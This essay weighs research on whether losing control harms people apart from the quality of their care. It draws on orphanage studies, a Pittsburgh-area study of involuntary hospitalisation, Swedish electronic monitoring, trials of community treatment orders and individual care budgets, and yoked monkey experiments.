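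*A Comparison of the Wellbeing of Orphans and Abandoned Children Ages 6–12* compared 1,357 children in institutions with 1,480 orphaned or abandoned children living in the community. The institutional children were no worse off in health, growth, emotional wellbeing or thinking, and generally did better. How institutions compare depends heavily on the alternative. The Bucharest researchers compared crowded institutions with foster families they had selected and supported, whereas many of the community families were probably poor and had no such help.

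Three years into the study, *Factors affecting the psychosocial well-being of orphan and separated children* analysed 2,013 of the children, 923 of them in institutions. All four of its measures of care quality predicted the children's psychological and social wellbeing. Among children who received care of similar quality, whether high or low, those in institutions and those in families fared about equally well.

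This result counts against the idea that living in an institution is harmful whatever the care is like. But it doesn't show that nothing else about an institution matters once care is equal. The study didn't assign children to their homes, so families or officials may have sent healthier children to institutions, or the institutions may have preferred them. If institutions make care worse, adjusting for care quality could also hide some of the harm they do. And the result is little evidence about loss of control unless the two groups differed in how much control they had. An eight-year-old living with an aunt has to follow the aunt's rules, and may have no more say than a child in a small group home.

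### From infants and staffing cuts to adults without control

Neglect harms infants and adults differently. Infants are still developing the abilities that neglect damages, and six months is a large part of their lives so far. An adult who spends six dull months in a nursing home won't lose IQ points in the same way, but a frail adult can die within days because nobody noticed an infection. The orphanage studies therefore can't be used to estimate how much neglect harms adults, but they do show that poor care can cause lasting harm to people who had almost no control to lose.

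Early neglect may also reduce control later. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, a PsyPost article, reports on a study of how the Bucharest participants coped with everyday tasks at 18. Someone who struggles with such tasks may depend on others to make decisions for her. In a survey of adults in institutions, the same person would then have little control and poor wellbeing, with childhood neglect as the confounder.

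Staffing studies have the opposite weakness. They cover adults, but extra staff may give residents more choice as well as better care. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording bedtimes, outings, locked doors and refused requests before and after a staffing change. If those stayed the same, any improvement in residents' mood would be stronger evidence of the effect of care. Until someone does this, deaths from treatable illness are the best evidence from nursing homes, although they don't show how residents felt.

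The Danish and Romanian results rule out the simplest argument against institutions, that residents do badly only because they have lost control. A shortage of nurses was enough to cause deaths among people whose legal position and living arrangements had hardly changed, and children with almost no control to lose did much better once someone looked after them properly.

Neither result shows that losing control is harmless. In the invented example, poor care lowers the score of people without control from 68 to 40. If free people with good care also scored 68, losing control under good care would not lower the score at all, but if they scored 98, it would lower the score by 30 points. A study that follows only people without control would measure the same 28-point harm from poor care in both cases.

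## Measuring what stigma and the loss of home and work do

Even when care is good, people who enter an institution can face stigma and lose their home or work. A woman who spends two weeks in a well-run psychiatric ward may come out with no job and rent owing, and her sister may now be nervous about leaving the children with her. If she is miserable three months later, any of these could be the reason, rather than the two weeks in which other people made her decisions.

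Some of these harms come from stigma. Others are practical losses that would happen even if nobody thought less of her. For example, an employer may dismiss a worker who disappears for two weeks, even if the employer never learns where she was.

| Source of harm | Example | How researchers could isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma from staff | A nurse treats a patient's stomach pain as a symptom of her mental illness | Show staff the same case notes with and without a psychiatric label |
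| Stigma from the public | An employer rejects her because she has been a patient | Send employers matching applications with and without the label |
| Self-stigma | She thinks less of herself and stops applying for jobs | Follow people with similar symptoms before and after a diagnosis |
| Practical loss | She misses two weeks of work and loses her job | Compare patients whose jobs and homes someone protects with patients who have no such help |

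Lost control can contribute to all four. For example, a patient who can't get to a phone can't explain her absence to her employer and may lose her job as a result. That job loss, like neglect that follows from powerlessness, belongs in the total effect of losing control but not in the direct effect.

### What a label does

Sociologists have long argued about how much damage a psychiatric label does by itself. Early labelling theorists held that it could produce lasting mental illness, because people come to behave as others expect them to. In the 1980s Bruce Link and his colleagues proposed a weaker version, modified labelling theory. They argued that everyone learns while growing up how other people treat mental patients, but that this belief has little effect on someone until a doctor diagnoses her and she expects to be treated that way herself. She may then hide her history or avoid anyone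 who might reject her, and can lose friends and jobs as a result, even if nobody has turned her away.

If the theory is right, expecting rejection should go with worse outcomes among people who have the label, but not among people with similar symptoms who have never had it. This is difficult to test because depression also makes people expect rejection, so researchers need to follow people who started with the same symptoms. Even then, a patient who expects rejection may have experienced a lot of it, in which case the harm comes from the public's stigma rather than from her expectation.

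Experiments with job applications can better isolate employers' reactions. If two applications differ only in whether they mention a criminal record, a difference in replies can't come from time spent in prison or a lack of skills. But these experiments count employers' replies, so they don't measure how much rejection lowers wellbeing. Evidence about stigma from staff has other problems, as Rosenhan's hospital study showed.

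### Strict and lenient physicians

In Pennsylvania, an emergency physician can order up to five days in a psychiatric hospital for anyone she judges dangerous to themselves or others because of mental illness. A court can then extend the stay. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied 16,630 people aged 18 to 64 who were first evaluated for involuntary hospitalisation between 2014 and 2023 in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Physicians hospitalised 78 percent of them and tried to pick those at greatest risk, so a direct comparison with the rest would mix the effects of hospitalisation with existing differences in risk.

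The researchers instead used the fact that luck largely determined which physician evaluated a patient. Patients join a list ordered by urgency, and the next physician to become free takes the most urgent case. The evaluation must happen within two hours of arrival, which leaves little time to arrange for a particular physician. Physicians differ a good deal in how often they hospitalise the people they evaluate. According to Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a summary on the New York Fed's blog, the rate is 64 percent for physicians near the lenient end and 93 percent for those near the strict end.

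Economists call a physician's strictness an instrument, meaning something that changes who gets a treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Distance was the instrument in the study of nursing home buyouts. Emanuel and colleagues compared only patients who came to the same hospital in the same month and at the same time of day. They measured each physician's strictness from her other cases, so a patient's own condition couldn't affect the figure.

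A simplified example shows how the calculation works. Suppose a strict and a lenient physician each evaluate 10,000 similar patients. The strict one hospitalises 9,300 and the lenient one 6,400, a difference of 2,900. If 75 more of the strict physician's patients later face a violent-crime charge, the extra hospitalisations are the only known reason, so each added an average risk of:

75 / 2,900 = 2.6 percentage points

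In the real data, physicians who were 10 points stricter by this measure were 8.3 percentage points more likely to hospitalise a given patient. Their patients were 0.21 percentage points more likely to face a violent-crime charge within three months. Dividing 0.21 by 8.3 gives about 2.5 percentage points, and the published estimate, from unrounded figures, is 2.6.

Some patients are so clearly dangerous that any physician would hospitalise them, and others are so clearly safe that none would. Changing the physician makes no difference to either group, so the estimate applies only to people whom some physicians would hospitalise and others would release, about 43 percent of the total. Statisticians call these people compliers, and Emanuel and colleagues call them judgement calls. Even if hospitalisation harms them on average, it could still save the lives of people whom every physician would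 hospitalise.

Nobody can tell which individual patients were judgement calls, because each patient had only one evaluating physician. Which patients count as judgement calls also depends on local practice. Allegheny County hospitalises a large share of the people its physicians evaluate, perhaps partly because of a fatal shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. In a county that hospitalised fewer people, the borderline patients would probably be more ill, and hospitalisation might help them.

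### More charges and more deaths

The table gives the estimates for judgement calls in the three months after evaluation. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Risk if released | Added by hospitalisation | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent-crime charge | 3.3% | 2.6 points | 0.4 to 4.8 points |
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 1.0 point | 0.2 to 1.8 points |

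Among 1,000 such patients, hospitalisation would lead to about 26 more people facing charges and 10 more deaths. Both risks nearly double, but the doubling is less certain than it sounds because nobody can identify which patients were judgement calls, so the risks they would have faced if released are also estimates. For deaths from natural causes, the same method produces a risk slightly below zero after five months, which is impossible. Only about 0.4 percent of all released patients, roughly 15 people, died by suicide or overdose within three months.

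The result for deaths is also the less robust of the two. The main analysis leaves out deaths after a criminal charge, because jail may prevent some suicides and overdoses. When Emanuel and colleagues included those deaths, the effect fell to 0.7 points and was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. Two other ways of constructing the instrument gave effects of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which were also not significant. The effect on violent-crime charges stayed between 1.7 and 4.6 points in every version. But the estimate for all criminal charges was only 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance.

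### Whether the hospitalised patients were sicker

In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the writer Freddie deBoer objects that the hospitalised patients were sicker to begin with. Among patients whose diagnoses the county could see, 45 percent of those hospitalised had a serious mental illness, compared with 29 percent of those released. He likens the paper's comparison to giving antibiotics only to people with severe infections and then finding that people with colds recover more often.

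The study compared the patients of strict physicians with those of lenient ones, and both groups include people who were hospitalised and people who were not. Illness can bias that comparison only if strict physicians tended to get sicker patients. Welle made this point when the psychiatrist Awais Aftab put deBoer's criticisms to him in *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*. The objection would be decisive if the study had compared hospitalised patients with released ones. A direct comparison of those two groups in fact shows no significant difference in either outcome.

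The researchers also checked whether stricter physicians saw different kinds of patients. Patients' recorded characteristics, including the reason for the referral and earlier emergency visits, strongly predicted whether they were hospitalised but didn't significantly predict how strict their physician was (p = 0.25). Adjusting for these characteristics hardly changed the results.

These checks can't cover what the records leave out, such as how agitated someone was on arrival. deBoer imagines a physician who times his breaks to avoid certain patients, or a nurse who steers difficult cases to a colleague she dislikes. To produce the results, such habits would have to be common and send riskier patients to stricter physicians within the same shift. One small warning sign is that patients with an earlier violent-crime charge differed slightly from other patients in how strict their physicians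 were. This could be chance, given how many characteristics were tested, and the analysis adjusts for it.

The method also assumes that physicians affect patients only by deciding whether to hospitalise them. deBoer doubts this, because physicians also give advice and make referrals. Emanuel and colleagues reply that a different team treats patients on the ward and decides whether to ask a court for more time. Among hospitalised patients, those with stricter physicians were no more likely to have their stay extended.

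That answer works for patients who are hospitalised, but those sent home may have had help only from the evaluating physician. If lenient physicians are also better at calming people down and arranging support, their patients would do better for that reason, and hospitalisation would look more harmful than it is. Psychiatrists in the county tend to hospitalise fewer people than other physicians do. Comparing patients within the same hospital and shift removes some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

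The method also assumes that strict physicians are strict about broadly the same patients. A physician who holds anyone suicidal but releases aggressive people could have the same overall rate as a colleague who does the opposite. Welle told Aftab that physicians' tendencies are "fairly constant" across types of patient, but the correlations between types range from about 0.19 to 0.40. Random variation lowers these correlations, because the average physician evaluated only 39 of the patients. When the researchers measured strictness separately for patients who had and hadn't attempted suicide, the effects were 2.8 points for charges and 1.5 for deaths, so physicians' inconsistency probably doesn't explain the results.

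deBoer's complaint about rare outcomes has more force than Welle allows. Welle answers that the results would not be significant if the sample were too small. But as the Connecticut nursing home study illustrated, a significant result from a small number of deaths is likely to exaggerate the effect. The study is also a working paper that had not gone through peer review when Welle gave the interview, and nobody has yet repeated it in another county. It is reasonably good evidence that hospitalising borderline patients in Allegheny County did them no good on average over three months, and weaker evidence about how much harm it did.

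### Lost earnings and housing

The researchers could match a little under half the sample to state wage records, and 56 percent of those matched had worked at some point in the previous year. In the quarter after the evaluation, hospitalisation reduced judgement-call patients' earnings by an estimated $1,128 (95 percent confidence interval about $160 to $2,090).

Emanuel and colleagues describe this as a 19 percent fall, but they divide a loss averaged over everyone, with or without a job, by the earlier earnings of people who had jobs. Released judgement-call patients earned an estimated $1,253 on average in that quarter, including those who earned nothing. Measured against that average, hospitalisation reduced earnings by about 90 percent. The interval is too wide for either percentage to be reliable, but the loss was probably not small for the people who had been working.

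The evidence on housing is weaker. Among people who hadn't used a homeless shelter in the past year, hospitalisation raised the share who used one in the next month by 1.5 percentage points, from about 1.2 percent. This increase is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect after the second month is not significant even at that level.

Stigma and practical loss could each explain these figures. A patient may lose her room because she can't pay for it, or because her housemates don't want to live with someone a physician has called dangerous. Wage and shelter records don't show which happened.

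The results also don't show whether lost work led to the deaths. Emanuel and colleagues found no significant fall in earnings among patients held for five days or less, but they estimated that deaths in this group rose by 1.4 points, significant at the 10 percent level. If both findings are right, something other than lost pay must have caused some of the deaths. But physicians and courts hold people longer if they consider them sicker, so splitting patients by length of stay brings back the selection problem that the instrument was meant to solve.

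### Why the study can't isolate lost control

When a strict physician hospitalises a patient, many things change at once. She can't leave, staff decide when she eats and sleeps, and they may medicate her without her consent. She also gets treatment, shares a ward with other people in crisis, misses work and may receive a large bill. Using physician strictness as an instrument, researchers can estimate only the combined effect of these changes. To separate the effect of lost control from that of lost work, they would need something else that varied among hospitalised patients, such as a law that protected only some people's jobs.

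Emanuel and colleagues tried to separate one part, the experience of being reported and taken to hospital, often by police. When relatives or friends ask for an evaluation, a county official decides whether to approve it, and some officials approve 73 percent of requests while others approve 95 percent. The researchers used this variation as a second instrument. They estimated the effect of an evaluation on deaths at 0.6 points, but the standard error was 1.5 points, so the true effect could be large in either direction. The main results don't include the effect of being reported and taken to hospital, because every patient in them had already been through it.

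Emanuel and colleagues cite some more direct evidence about coercion, a 2020 study by Jordan and McNiel in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide after they left. Losing control could be the reason, but more desperate patients may also resist admission more and so feel more coerced.

About 63 percent of the hospital stays lasted five days or less, so most patients spent most of the three months back in charge of their own lives, and the study mainly measures the after-effects of a short stay. It is poor evidence about how people fare while someone else decides for them, or when they lose control permanently. It also compares hospital with release and a referral to voluntary care, so any benefit of treatment on the ward reduces the harm it measures.

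### A curfew at home instead of prison

A Swedish reform changed fewer things at once, because it kept offenders confined but out of prison. From January 1997, people with sentences of up to three months could apply to serve them at home with an electronic tag. Those who were tagged had to stay home all day except for approved activities such as work, study or treatment. About three quarters of those eligible applied, and the prison service accepted 87 percent of applicants.

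*The Effects of Electronic Monitoring on Offenders and their Families* (Grenet, Grönqvist and Niknami, 2024) compares changes in outcomes for this group with those for people sentenced to between four and twelve months, who couldn't apply. The table shows the reform's effect over the three years after trial.

| | Effect of the reform | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | −2.9 points | −4.7% |
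| Convicted again | −1.4 points | −2.2% |
| Employed | +3.5 points | +13.1% |
| Average earnings | | +22.1% |

These averages include people who went to prison anyway. The reform reduced the share who were imprisoned by about 30 percentage points, so dividing the averages by 0.30, the same method used for the Pennsylvania study, gives a rough effect for the people it kept out. Their risk of another arrest would have fallen by about 10 points (2.9 / 0.30), and their chance of employment would have risen by about 12 points. This assumes that the reform affected no one else.

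People with shorter sentences had stronger ties to work from the start, so an improving job market could have helped them more than it helped the comparison group. But the gap between the groups had been fairly steady before 1997, and when Grenet and colleagues pretended the reform had happened a year earlier, they found no significant effect.

Confining people at home instead of in prison for short sentences made a considerable difference to work and a smaller one to crime. Home confinement also restricts movement, so this suggests that much of the harm of a short prison sentence comes from other parts of imprisonment.

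Those other parts still include some loss of control. People on tags had chosen them over prison, could decide what to cook and when to go to bed, and worked an average of 31.5 hours a week. The reform therefore gave offenders more say over their lives as well as sparing them prison, and the study can't show how much of the benefit came from each.

People on tags were also banned from using alcohol and drugs, and the prison service enforced the ban with tests. More than half of them had been convicted of drink- or drug-driving. Repeat convictions fell for violence and drunk driving, but not significantly for theft and drug offences, so the sobriety rules may account for some of the improvement. But the rules applied for three months at most, and employment was still higher in the second and third years.

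The stigma of a conviction remained, since the sentence stayed on record and the prison service told people's current employers about the tag. But later employers would not see an unexplained gap in the applicant's work history. About half of the rise in employment came from people moving to new employers and half from people who had been out of work, while the share who stayed with the same employer didn't change significantly. We would expect this if prison makes new employers wary. But people at home also have more time to look for jobs than people in prison, and Grenet and colleagues had no data that could separate the two explanations.

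To isolate the effect of losing control, researchers would have to compare people who keep their homes and jobs and differ only in whether someone else can overrule their decisions. Trials of compulsory outpatient treatment come closer to this comparison.

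## Comparing people with more and less control under equal care

Hospital stays, prison sentences and moves into nursing homes change much else in a person's life besides control. A few experiments come closer to changing control alone. In psychiatry, researchers have randomly assigned patients living at home to longer or shorter periods of legal supervision while they kept using the same services. In social care, researchers have let some people spend their own care budget. In one laboratory, infant monkeys got the same food and treats at the same moments, but only some of them could trigger the deliveries.

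### Six months of supervision or eight days

England and Wales introduced community treatment orders in 2008 for people leaving psychiatric hospital after an involuntary stay. A patient on an order lives at home but has to accept monitoring. Her psychiatrist can also require her to live at a certain address, keep appointments or take medication. Nobody may medicate her by force outside hospital, but the psychiatrist can recall her to hospital for up to 72 hours. An order lasts up to six months and is renewable.

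Burns, Rugkåsa and colleagues (2013), in *Community treatment orders for patients with psychosis (OCTET)*, compared these orders with an older arrangement called Section 17 leave, after the part of the law that allows it. Patients on leave go home for hours, days or occasionally weeks, while doctors keep the power to readmit them at once. Doctors usually use leave to check that someone is well enough to become a voluntary patient. The OCTET trial randomly assigned 336 patients with psychosis to either a community treatment order or Section 17 leave, and analysed 333 of them. They were about 40 years old on average, and half had been ill for 12 years or more.

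In OCTET, the first spell of supervision at home lasted a median of 183 days for patients assigned to orders and 8 days for those assigned to leave. Both groups had about two contacts a month with mental health services. Because the groups differed greatly in supervision but hardly at all in clinical contact, OCTET is a more direct test of lost control than the Allegheny County study of hospitalisation.

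| After 12 months | Community treatment order | Section 17 leave |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted to hospital | 36% | 36% |
| Symptoms (24 to 168, higher is worse) | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Functioning (1 to 100, higher is better) | 39.0 | 39.7 |

The estimated risk of readmission was the same on an order as on leave (risk ratio 1.0, 95 percent confidence interval 0.75 to 1.33). The small differences in symptoms and functioning could easily be due to chance.

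In *Cost and quality-of-life impacts of community treatment orders (CTOs)*, Simon, Mayer and colleagues (2020) looked at how 328 of the patients rated their own lives. One questionnaire asked about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Another, more relevant here, measured capabilities, or what people are able to do and be. After a year, patients on orders scored 70.1 out of 100 for capabilities, and patients on leave scored 67.8. The difference was statistically significant, but the patients on orders had started 2.1 points ahead, so the two groups improved by almost the same amount.

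These results depend heavily on estimated answers. More than half of the health ratings were missing at 12 months, and only 67 patients had complete answers on capabilities. Simon and colleagues filled the gaps with predictions based on age, diagnosis, time in hospital and similar facts. If the patients who most resented their orders had stopped answering questionnaires, we could not tell from these predictions.

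Longer-term results point the same way. *Community treatment orders and social outcomes for patients with psychosis* (2017) reports interviews with 114 of the patients four years after the trial assigned them. Patients who had spent longer on orders had similar social networks, health-related quality of life and capabilities to the others, and the two original groups did not differ either. But those interviewed were only a third of the sample, and all were living in the community, so the results exclude anyone who had done badly enough to be back in hospital.

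### What a null result says about harm

Burns and colleagues designed OCTET to detect a benefit from the orders, which Parliament had introduced to keep people out of hospital. The trial was large enough to detect a fall in readmissions from 48 to 32 percent but did not find one, which is a problem for supporters of the orders. The same figures can also be used to examine whether lost control does harm, by checking whether people under the orders did worse than the comparison group.

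The absolute difference in readmissions was close to zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 percentage points in either direction (calculated from the published counts). If longer supervision caused 5 more patients in every 100 to be readmitted, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in six chance of detecting it. OCTET therefore rules out a very large increase in readmissions, but not a moderate one.

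Readmission is also an awkward measure of harm. Close supervision could prevent some admissions by keeping patients well. It could also cause others, because staff notice a relapse sooner and have the power to act on it. If the two effects were about equal, patients under close supervision would have about the same readmission rate as other patients, even though supervision had changed their lives.

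The symptom scores are more informative. Their interval excludes the possibility that being assigned to an order worsened symptoms by more than about 1.1 points, while patients typically differed from one another by about 12 points. This is fairly good evidence that the longer supervision did not make symptoms much worse, at least among the patients who gave a final interview. For functioning, the interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. A person can be miserable about her situation without her symptoms or functioning getting worse.

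The trial also made little difference to how coerced patients felt. The Cochrane review *Compulsory community and involuntary outpatient treatment for people with severe mental disorders* (Kisely, Campbell and O'Reilly, 2017) reports perceived coercion for 182 OCTET patients. Those on orders scored half a point lower than those on leave, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients on leave had recently been detained too, and may have felt just as much under the hospital's power. Or an order may have affected daily life so little that patients rarely thought about it. In either case, OCTET changed actual control without measurably changing this part of perceived control, so it can't show how much harm feeling controlled would cause.

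### How different the two groups' lives were

The groups differed less over the whole year than the contrast between 183 and 8 days suggests, because those figures count only the first spell at home under the assigned regime. When Burns and colleagues added later spells and patients who switched, the median time under any legal compulsion was 255 days in one group and 102 in the other. So the trial compared more compulsion with less, and neither group was fully free. Random assignment was lawful because the trial's lawyers couldn't say which regime was more restrictive while it lasted.

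Many patients also didn't get the regime they were randomly assigned. Of the 166 assigned to an order, 35 left hospital without one, and clinicians moved 40 of the 167 on leave to an order. Another 13 patients never left hospital during the year. Clinicians had to be free to change a patient's regime because the law didn't allow a trial to decide it.

As a result, about 75 percent of one group and 24 percent of the other went onto an order, a gap of 51 percentage points. Dividing the difference in readmission rates by that gap, as in the Allegheny County study, gives a rough estimate of the effect on patients whose regime depended on random assignment. The estimate stays near zero, but the confidence interval widens to about 20 points either way. OCTET's result is therefore compatible with an order preventing readmission for one in five of these patients, or causing it for one in five.

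Leaving out the 75 patients who switched doesn't solve the problem, although Burns and colleagues got similar results when they tried it. Kisely and colleagues point out that clinicians probably moved patients from leave to an order because they were harder to manage, and skipped the order for patients who were doing well. Leaving out both kinds of patients removes some of the sickest people from one group and some of the healthiest from the other, so the comparison is no longer randomized.

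Of the 442 patients the researchers assessed for the trial, 91 refused to take part. People who hate being supervised have a good reason to refuse a study that may bring them six months of supervision, so the trial may have missed many of those whom an order would have hurt most. It may also have missed those whom an order would have helped most, because clinicians kept some patients out of the trial when they were sure they wanted an order for them, especially if the family was pressing for one.

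Care outside the health service differed more between the groups than clinical contact did. Simon and colleagues valued the time that relatives and friends gave at £6,138 a year for each patient on an order and £2,964 for each patient on leave. If the extra company and practical help improved patients' lives, it could have hidden some harm from the loss of control. The orders may not have caused this difference, since 41 percent of patients assigned to them had an identified carer at the start, compared with 32 percent of those assigned to leave.

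Even patients who spent the whole year on an order lost only a modest amount of control, since they still decided how to spend their days. They could also challenge the order before a tribunal with the power to end it, and patients assigned to orders had nearly twice as many of these hearings. OCTET is decent evidence that several more months of light supervision, with regular care and a right of appeal, do no dramatic harm to people who have already been detained several times. It has little bearing on someone who loses control over nearly everything and has nobody to appeal to.

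### Court orders compared with voluntary treatment

Two American trials, in North Carolina and New York, had a cleaner comparison. Courts ordered one group of patients to accept outpatient treatment, while the other group was free to refuse it. Kisely and colleagues pooled the two trials, which had 416 patients in total.

| Within about a year | Court order | Voluntary treatment | Risk ratio (95 percent interval) |
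|---|---|---|---|
| Readmitted to hospital | 45% | 46% | 0.98 (0.79 to 1.21) |
| Took medication as agreed | 50% | 51% | 0.99 (0.83 to 1.19) |
| Felt coerced | 30% | 22% | 1.36 (0.97 to 1.89) |

The medication row matters because a court order could have changed patients' treatment as well as their freedom. The two groups took their medication about equally often, so that part of their care was roughly the same for both. Their quality of life did not differ significantly.

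Kisely and colleagues describe the result for coercion as no clear difference, since the interval includes 1. But nearly all of the interval lies above 1, and adding OCTET gives a similar ratio of 1.30, from 0.98 to 1.71. Compulsion probably makes some people feel coerced who otherwise wouldn't. The two trials also disagreed, with patients under court orders feeling more coerced in North Carolina but not in New York. In New York, some patients in the voluntary group, and their case managers, reportedly believed that they were under an order, and police refused to bring in people who broke their orders. Because of these problems, the New York trial couldn't measure the effect of compulsion very well. It also lost track of 45 percent of its patients.

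The one clear benefit was in North Carolina, where about 16 percent of patients under court orders became victims of crime within a year, compared with 31 percent of voluntary patients. Kisely and colleagues can't tell whether the compulsion itself protected people or whether they got more intensive treatment. The second explanation is plausible because an order binds services as well as patients, so staff may feel obliged to give patients on orders priority and to follow up when they miss an appointment. *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions* suggests that the apparent benefits of compulsion may come mainly from this duty on services. If so, losing control could bring people better care, rather than the neglect that is usually feared, and the better care could hide any harm the compulsion did.

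Some researchers think the three trials have had too much influence. Segal and Badran, in *Cochrane meta-analysis fuels invalid skepticism about compulsory community treatment effectiveness*, argue that studies without random assignment have found benefits in places that fully support the orders. Their complaint about poor implementation fits New York well. But many of these studies compare the same patients before and after an order. Clinicians apply for orders when patients are at their worst, and most such patients would improve somewhat with or without an order. A 2018 review of 41 studies also found no consistent evidence that compulsory treatment in the community reduces readmissions or shortens hospital stays, according to *Temporal patterns and individual characteristics of compulsory treatment orders for mental disorders*, a Scottish study.

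Averages may also hide people at the extremes. An Australian study of patients' views by Lawn, Zirnsak and colleagues (2026) is titled *‘Traumatic to Say the Least; It Still Affects Me’*. A trial could report no difference if a few people suffered lasting distress while a similar number were glad to have been kept on their medication.

### Giving people their own care budget

Compulsion takes control away, but researchers can also make the comparison by giving more control to people who depend on care. Thirteen English local authorities gave people more control through individual budgets. Each authority told people how much money they could have for support and let them decide how to spend it, instead of arranging a home help or a place at a day centre for them. People could take the money in cash or have the authority or someone else manage it.

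*Evaluation of the Individual Budgets Pilot Programme* (Glendinning, Challis and colleagues, 2008) reports a randomised trial of individual budgets. One group was offered a budget straight away, while the other kept its existing support for at least six months. Researchers then interviewed about 950 people, including disabled adults, people with mental health problems and older people.

| | Offered a budget | Existing support |
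|---|---|---|
| Felt in control of daily life, everyone | 48% | 41% |
| Felt in control of daily life, older people | 42% | 43% |
| High psychological distress, older people | 45% | 29% |
| The same, without answers from relatives or other proxies | 36% | 31% |

High distress here means a score of 4 or more on the General Health Questionnaire, a 12-question screening test for mental health problems. The gap of 16 percentage points among older people was statistically significant, with an interval from about 4 to 28 points. On the face of it, giving older people control made them unhappier.

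There are good reasons to doubt that reading. Older people who were offered a budget felt no more in control than the others, so a greater sense of control can't have caused their distress. Much of the gap also came from proxies, mostly relatives, who answered for people too frail or confused to answer themselves. When Glendinning and colleagues left those answers out, the gap shrank to 5 points and was no longer significant. If proxies answered for equal shares of the two groups, they must have reported high distress for about two thirds of the people they answered for in the budget group and about a quarter in the other group. Relatives who had just taken on managing the money may have been describing their own distress.

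Chance could also explain the difference in the share of older people above the distress cut-off. The report compares five measures in each of four groups of users, and two of the 20 comparisons were significant. If budgets had no effect and the measures were unrelated, two or more significant results would occur about a quarter of the time. The other significant result was a better quality of life among people with mental health problems. Older people's average distress score did not differ significantly. The researchers also found no significant differences between groups in the effect of budgets.

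Moran, Glendinning and colleagues (2013), in *Older people's experiences of cash-for-care schemes*, take the result more seriously, and the interviews give them some reason to. Many older people worried about overspending, filling in forms wrongly or falling out with a carer they employed. If a carer doesn't work out, an agency can send another the next morning, but someone who employs her own may have to dismiss her and then manage without. One man said he had kept records and receipts all his working life and didn't want to start again.

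The people who managed easily tended to have had practice, such as keeping a club's books, or had a son who was an accountant. This suggests that support explains much of the difference. Disabled adults of working age could often turn to others who had run their own care for years, whereas older people often came to social services in a crisis, when they felt ill and found decisions hard. The pilot also often gave people the power to decide how they were cared for together with the job of running a payroll, although the two are separate. A fairer test of control would give everyone in both groups as much help with the paperwork as they wanted.

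The groups also spent the money on different things. Older people had smaller budgets than younger adults, and Moran and colleagues found that they spent most of the money on personal care, with little left for going out or seeing people. A woman who spends her whole budget on help with washing and dressing has gained a choice of who washes her. Among older people who already had support, 39 percent had made no changes and planned none. Budgets seem to have given people with mental health problems access to kinds of support that the usual services didn't offer. Their better quality of life could therefore come from better care, with control only the means of getting it.

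Moran and colleagues review earlier and smaller studies with more encouraging results, in which older people reported more choice, more happiness and satisfaction with schemes of this kind. But in most research of this sort, the participants had chosen to take the cash, and people who volunteer to manage their own care are likely to be the ones who enjoy it or have someone to help. Satisfaction also doesn't guarantee low distress, because someone can be pleased with the carer she chose and still worry about the invoices. In the English trial, 49 percent of people offered a budget were very or extremely satisfied with their help, compared with 43 percent of the others, but average distress in the two groups was almost identical.

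### When more control brings no measurable gain

The results for the whole sample are harder to reconcile with the view that control is important for wellbeing. After adjusting for disability, age and other differences, Glendinning and colleagues found that a budget multiplied the odds of reporting a higher level of control by about 1.7. But neither psychological wellbeing nor quality of life improved.

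Some rough arithmetic makes this less surprising. The rise from 41 to 48 percent corresponds to about 0.18 standard deviations of felt control. Suppose the whole correlation of 0.33 between autonomy and wellbeing in nursing homes were causal, with none of it due to good care or good health. Wellbeing should then have risen by:

0.18 × 0.33 = 0.06 standard deviations

About 830 people answered the distress questionnaire, so the 95 percent interval extends about 0.14 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The trial was larger than most experiments on control, but it could not reliably have detected a change of 0.06 standard deviations. Its null result is consistent with control having no effect or an effect as large as the most optimistic reading of the surveys implies.

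Delays weakened the test further. Some people had only just got their budget when they were interviewed, and others were still waiting for a support plan. Many in the comparison group already received direct payments, an older scheme that also let people buy their own care. Social workers were sometimes reluctant to let people spend as freely as the rules allowed. The trial mostly measured the first few months of a partial transfer of control, including the stress of setting it up.

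*Personalisation through individual budgets*, a later article on the pilot, concludes that budgets clearly helped some groups but shouldn't be a "one-size-fits-all" approach, which is sensible advice for a council. The trial chiefly shows that people can find new responsibilities a burden, and that being offered more control doesn't always make them feel they have it. It doesn't show that they would be content to lose the control they already had. An older man who turns down a budget because he likes his present arrangements has made a decision about his care that the council has accepted.

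### Monkeys with the same treats

Researchers can never make care exactly equal for people, but they can get closer with animals in a yoked experiment. One animal, the master, has a lever or some other device that works. A second animal has a device that does nothing, and the experimenter gives it whatever the master receives, at the same moment. If the two turn out differently, the amount of food or the number of shocks can't be the reason.

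The most famous yoked experiments used electric shocks, which the master animal could switch off and the yoked animal could not. They are a poor model of life under a kind custodian. An animal that can't stop a shock has good reason to be afraid, and its fear can be explained without a theory of autonomy. A kind custodian doesn't hurt people, so if something is wrong with the arrangement, it must be that good things arrive whatever people do.

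For *Control and early socioemotional development*, Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) raised 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five peer groups. In the master groups, the monkeys could operate devices that delivered food, water and treats. In the yoked groups, the devices did not work, and the monkeys received the same items whenever a master monkey obtained them. The researchers later showed the monkeys a mechanical toy robot and put them in an unfamiliar playroom. The master monkeys showed less fear of the robot and explored the playroom more.

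Of these experiments, this one comes closest to removing control while leaving comfort in place. The yoked monkeys got as much food and as many treats as the monkeys with control, but they grew up more timid. If the result holds, a good supply of food and treats doesn't make up for having no influence over it, at least for young monkeys.

It may not hold, though, because the 20 monkeys were raised in only five peer groups. Monkeys that grow up together share companions, quarrels and perhaps a bully, so the independent units are the groups rather than the animals. There are only ten ways to divide five groups into a set of two and a set of three. Even if every master group had been bolder than every yoked group, chance would produce that result at least one time in ten. An analysis that treats the animals as 20 separate cases does not account for this clustering. A further study in 2006 had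 only 12 monkeys, too few to make up for this.

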